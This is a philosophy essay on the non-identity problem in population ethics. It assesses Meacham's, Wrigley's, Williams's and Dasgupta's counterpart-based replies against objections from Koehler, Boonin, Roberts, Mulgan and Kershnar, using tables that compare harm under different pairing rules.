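Koehler calls Meacham's fourth condition, minimization, "a bit ad hoc" and suspects that he designed it to avoid difficulties such as the Absurd Conclusion. Meacham says the condition's main purpose is to stop the choice among otherwise acceptable pairings from affecting what the agent ought to do.

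That is a reason to have some rule for choosing, but other rules would work equally well. If we can create either one person at welfare level 10 or two people at levels 10 and 5, creating only one does no harm, but the harm of creating two depends on the rule we use.

| Rule for the remaining pairings | Harm of creating two people | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Use the one with the least harm | 0 | Either |
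| Use the one with the most harm | 5 | Create only one |
| Take the average | 2.5 | Create only one |

All three rules give a definite answer, and they agree about any choice between two outcomes with equal numbers of people, because the difference in harm then equals the difference in total welfare however we pair the future people. The Absurd Conclusion does not require minimization either, since the other two rules also treat people who live at the same time and people who live one after another alike. The support for minimization comes from the judgement that adding someone with a good life is permissible. Koehler is therefore right that minimization has little appeal apart from its results, though the judgement about Ann's parents is not one of those results.

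Meacham's decision to apply saturation before minimization is more open to the charge of being tailor-made than minimization itself, because the judgement about the couple depends on that order. Without it, Ann could be left without a counterpart, which would reduce the harm of conceiving now from 5 to 0, and the non-identity problem would return. One might defend minimization as giving the agent the benefit of the doubt, but that doesn't justify putting saturation first, since the full benefit of the doubt would allow Ann to have no counterpart. Apart from the verdicts, Meacham's only reason for this order is his unsupported suggestion that people naturally pair up as many individuals as they can.

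Meacham counts non-existence as a welfare level of 0 only when he compares it with existence, and Koehler makes a similar complaint about this. The complaint is weaker here because the zero makes no difference to Ann, whose life is worth living. Meacham introduced the zero to explain why it is wrong to create a miserable child, which people judge to be wrong even if they have never heard of the non-identity problem.

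### Boonin's demand for independent support

In his 2014 book, Boonin sets out a test for replies to the non-identity problem that he calls the independence requirement. As Kershnar (2015) explains it in a review, an objection to the argument that the mother did nothing wrong needs support other than the fact that it lets us reject that conclusion. In Milano's example, someone cannot reject the claim that every wrong act wrongs a particular person merely because doing so would allow the mother's choice to be wrong.

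Boonin gives verdicts about cases some weight as evidence. As Gardner (2019) explains in *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*, he also has a modesty requirement, which a solution fails if its implications are less plausible than the conclusion that the mother did nothing wrong. Boonin defends this requirement by pointing out that intuitions about plausibility gave rise to the problem. But if implausible verdicts count against a theory, plausible ones should count somewhat in its favour. The independence requirement is most reasonable if it means only that the judgement about the couple can't be a theory's sole support.

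Boonin applies this test strictly. According to Milano, Boonin rejects impersonal value partly because he sees no reason to believe in it except that it solves the non-identity problem. Milano replies that consequentialists have independent reasons to believe in it, including the direct intuition that of two outcomes with the same number of people, the one with more welfare is better. People who accept the test can therefore disagree about which theories pass it.

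The main counterpart proposals, and Dasgupta's related one, all have some independent support, but each leaves something open that has to be settled by the judgement about the couple or similar cases.

| Proposal | Independent support | What judgements about non-identity cases settle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrigley | Lewis's account of what could have happened | Having the same parents counts for more than having the same origins |
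| Williams | A psychological view of personal identity | People can be counterparts because their existence depends on the same decision |
| Meacham | Judgements about the size of populations | The rule pairs as many future people as possible |
| Dasgupta | Cases like the statue and the clay | The entity that could have had other origins is the one that matters |

Lewis published his theory in 1968, before philosophers had noticed the non-identity problem, so he cannot have designed it as a solution. Gibbard was also not thinking of future people when he described the statue and the clay. But Lewis's theory provides many counterpart relations, and unlimited essentialism provides many entities. Neither theory determines which relation or entity we should use to measure harm, and whether the couple harmed Ann depends on that choice.

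Wolf's argument from vague boundaries, in Roberts and Wasserman's edited collection, and Cooper's case against essential origins start further from ethics, since neither begins with a verdict about the couple. But Wolf has to add Parfit's No-Difference View to get from vague boundaries to treating the possible children as one, and Cooper never argues that two children like Ann and Beth are counterparts.

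### What critics take for granted

Dasgupta argues that his critics are the ones who beg the question. In his argument from badness, he combines the judgement that conceiving now was bad for the child with the comparative account of harm, and concludes that the child would have existed if the couple had waited. A critic may reply that the comparative account must be false, because conceiving now was bad for a child who would not otherwise have existed. But this reply assumes claim 4, which the argument calls into question.

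Dasgupta says the same about his argument from moral equivalence, which treats Nadia's decision not to wait as no less bad than Priya's injury to a foetus. A critic who denies that the acts are equally bad on the ground that Nadia would have had a different child if she had waited again assumes that her actual child would not have existed.

The charge is fair against critics who have no other reason, but some do have one. If a gunman shoots you in the arm when he would otherwise have shot you in the heart, the comparative account has trouble explaining how he harmed you, and this case doesn't involve conception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American legal scholars had rejected this "but for" test of harm by the 1930s, in the First Restatement of Torts. Dasgupta could accept the point and compare the child's life with the best life her parents could have given her.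 His argument would then show that she exists in some outcome that was open to them, which is nearly as useful to him.

Gardner argues instead from an account of harm. On this account, a condition is a harm for someone if she would be better off existing without it, and an act harms her if it causes that condition. Gardner points out that someone born blind could gain her sight at 15, so there is a possible world in which she exists and can see. Likewise, Ann would be better off without her impairment, and her parents caused it by creating a person who would have it. They therefore harmed her, even if they could not have had her in any other way. Because the argument rests on this account of harm, Gardner does not need to say whether Beth is someone else.

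Boonin replies that Gardner's solution only changes the meaning of "harm". Even if Ann's parents harmed her in Gardner's sense, it does not follow that they wronged her. This is a serious objection to Gardner, but it doesn't help Dasgupta, who needs the comparative account to be true.

A critic may also have separate evidence for claim 4. Using a premise that an opponent rejects does not beg the question if there are good reasons to believe it. Against Wrigley, a critic can cite Kripke's arguments and the common conviction that children from different eggs and sperm are different people. Dasgupta is harder to answer this way, because he agrees that something in Ann's place could not have had other origins. The critic has to show that this thing is the one that matters. Dorr and Hawthorne's view that only persons have moral status would help, if Kripke is right about persons.

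Dasgupta cannot persuade someone who is more confident that Ann would never have existed than that conceiving now was bad for her. The four claims can't all be true of a single entity, so any three of them imply that the fourth is false, but this doesn't show which one to give up.

### Reasoning from ethics to who someone is

Dasgupta defends using judgements about right and wrong to infer what would have existed. This may seem backwards, but Dasgupta argues that philosophers routinely do something similar when they discuss personal identity over time, or what makes someone today the same person as someone in the past. John Locke, for example, imagined that the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, entered the body of a cobbler. Locke thought everyone would see that the resulting man was the same person as the prince, and answerable only for what the prince had done. Few philosophers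 would reject the example merely because it appeals to responsibility.

The comparison shows that a moral judgement can be evidence about identity, but it helps less with future people. Locke could point to an existing connection, because the man in the cobbler's body remembers the prince's life. The judgement about responsibility suggests that this memory matters more than having the same body. Ann and Beth are also connected, since they have the same parents and the same place in the family, and a moral judgement could be evidence that this connection matters. But Wanda, born 300 years after the choice, has no special connection with anyone in the other outcome, so the moral judgement would have to create the connection as well as show that it matters.

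Judgements about identity over time also come from many practices, such as punishment, promises and people's concern for their own future, so philosophers can check judgements from one practice against those from another. Dasgupta relies on judgements about a smaller group of cases, most of which philosophers invented to discuss the non-identity problem.

Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons divided his brain and put each half in a new body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They could not both be him, since they would be two people. But he thought the operation would be about as good for him as ordinary survival.

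If he was right, a moral judgement can show which connections matter without showing which people are identical. The judgement that Ann has a complaint would then suggest that Beth's better life bears on what Ann can claim from her parents, but it would not show that anything in Ann's place would have existed to live that life. This supports reading Meacham's rule as only specifying whom to compare, and gives less support to Dasgupta's claim about what would have existed.

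### Explaining a wrong or only recording it

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roberts describes what may be an explanatory gap in all such proposals. They are supposed to explain the wrong by what is bad for this particular child, but Roberts asks whether they are "person affecting in name only" and really depend on what is bad for the world. A philosopher can close the gap by insisting that the two possible children are one person, but then needs a reason to believe it. Your father might never have met your mother, and might instead have had a very different first child at a very different time. Roberts accepts that we can devise a theory on which that child would have been you, but it is unclear why we should accept the theory.

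One way to look for the gap is to vary how two possible people are connected while keeping each person's welfare fixed. Suppose an agent's choice will create either Ann, with welfare 5, or another person, with welfare 10. We can then ask how the harm of creating Ann depends on the connection between them.

| The other possible person | Pairing by family and upbringing | Meacham's rule |
|---|---|---|
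| Beth, born a month later to the same parents | 5 | 5 |
| A half-sibling, born ten years later | Somewhere from 0 to 5, depending on the standard | 5 |
| A stranger on another continent | 0 | 5 |

When we pair people by family and upbringing, Ann's complaint depends on facts about her own life and the one she might have had. Under Meacham's rule, these facts make no difference. We could calculate the harm to future people from just a list of their welfare levels under each policy, without knowing who anybody was. For people who are already alive, we would need to know how each of them would fare under both policies.

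So if Meacham offers his treatment of future people as an explanation of how they have been wronged, the objection succeeds that his view is person-affecting in name only. He partly anticipates this when he says that a pairing is less faithful to person-affecting intuitions the more it departs from our intuitive judgements about who is who. The objection does not show that his verdicts are wrong. It also has less force against Wrigley and Williams when they compare children in the same family, but the similarities they rely on there don't help with Depletion, and a relation that covers more cases has less to do with the people it pairs.

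A rule that treats one thing as another can still have a good reason behind it. British tax law counts many gifts from the last seven years of a person's life towards the taxable value of the estate, because people could otherwise avoid the tax by giving everything away on their deathbeds. If Meacham's rule treats Beth as Ann's counterpart for moral purposes only, it also needs a reason of this sort.

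Tim Mulgan has offered a justification for treating different future people as the same, which Roberts summarises. Mulgan is a rule consequentialist, and holds that we should follow whichever moral code would produce the most welfare if most people in a society absorbed it. He thinks people naturally but mistakenly assume that the same people will exist whatever we do, and that an act can't be wrong unless it is worse for somebody. Together these mistakes lead people to condemn Depletion, and since they are easy to teach, Mulgan thinks the best code will include both. But we would then be teaching parents about Ann's loss only because doing so increases total welfare.

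Kershnar suggests a way to explain unease about such choices without pairing people with counterparts. Suppose God could create a trillion people with lives barely worth living, or a different trillion with long and excellent lives, and chooses the first group for no good reason. Kershnar thinks that God harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, but has too little love of happiness to be perfectly virtuous. He says much the same of a mother who has an impaired child because taking pills for two months is inconvenient. Under Meacham's rule, each of the trillion people God creates has a complaint against God. Anyone who finds Kershnar's explanation sufficient doesn't need those complaints to explain unease about God's choice, and so can't use that unease as evidence for the rule.

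### Choosing a relation before knowing how people fare

A counterpart relation would have better support if we could choose it without knowing its verdicts. Suppose we knew where, when and to whom each possible person would be born, but not how well anyone would live, and had to pair people across outcomes. Many of us might pair a couple's first child in one outcome with their first child in the other. If we then learned that Ann would have 5 and Beth 10, we could conclude that conceiving now was bad for Ann, and we would not have chosen the relation to reach that conclusion.

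Meacham's rule would fail this test as it stands. Saturation requires no information about welfare, but we have to know how everyone will fare before we can use minimization to select a pairing.

Someone who chose in this way would also have to accept less welcome results. If a couple have a healthy daughter whose welfare is 9, and waiting another month would have given them a child at 9.5, they have harmed their daughter by 0.5. Most parents would find this surprising. A defender could say that such a small harm is easy to justify, but could not drop the pairing of the two children just because the difference was small.

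Other attitudes could provide further evidence. Boonin observes that a child whose mother blinded her after birth would have good reason to resent it and to expect an apology and compensation. If a pairing matters for harm, it should matter for benefits too. Suppose the couple wait and have Beth, who is paired with Ann in the other outcome. On that pairing, her parents have made her better off by 5. Parents tell children that they waited until they could give them a proper home, and Beth would naturally be grateful. She may be grateful only for the care they took, but if she thinks of herself as having escaped a harder childhood, that supports pairing her with Ann without assuming that anybody did wrong.

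Such an attitude is harder to find towards a policy. People who live near an old forest may be grateful to those who planted it, but they are unlikely to think that they have escaped the lives of the strangers who would have been born if nobody had planted it.
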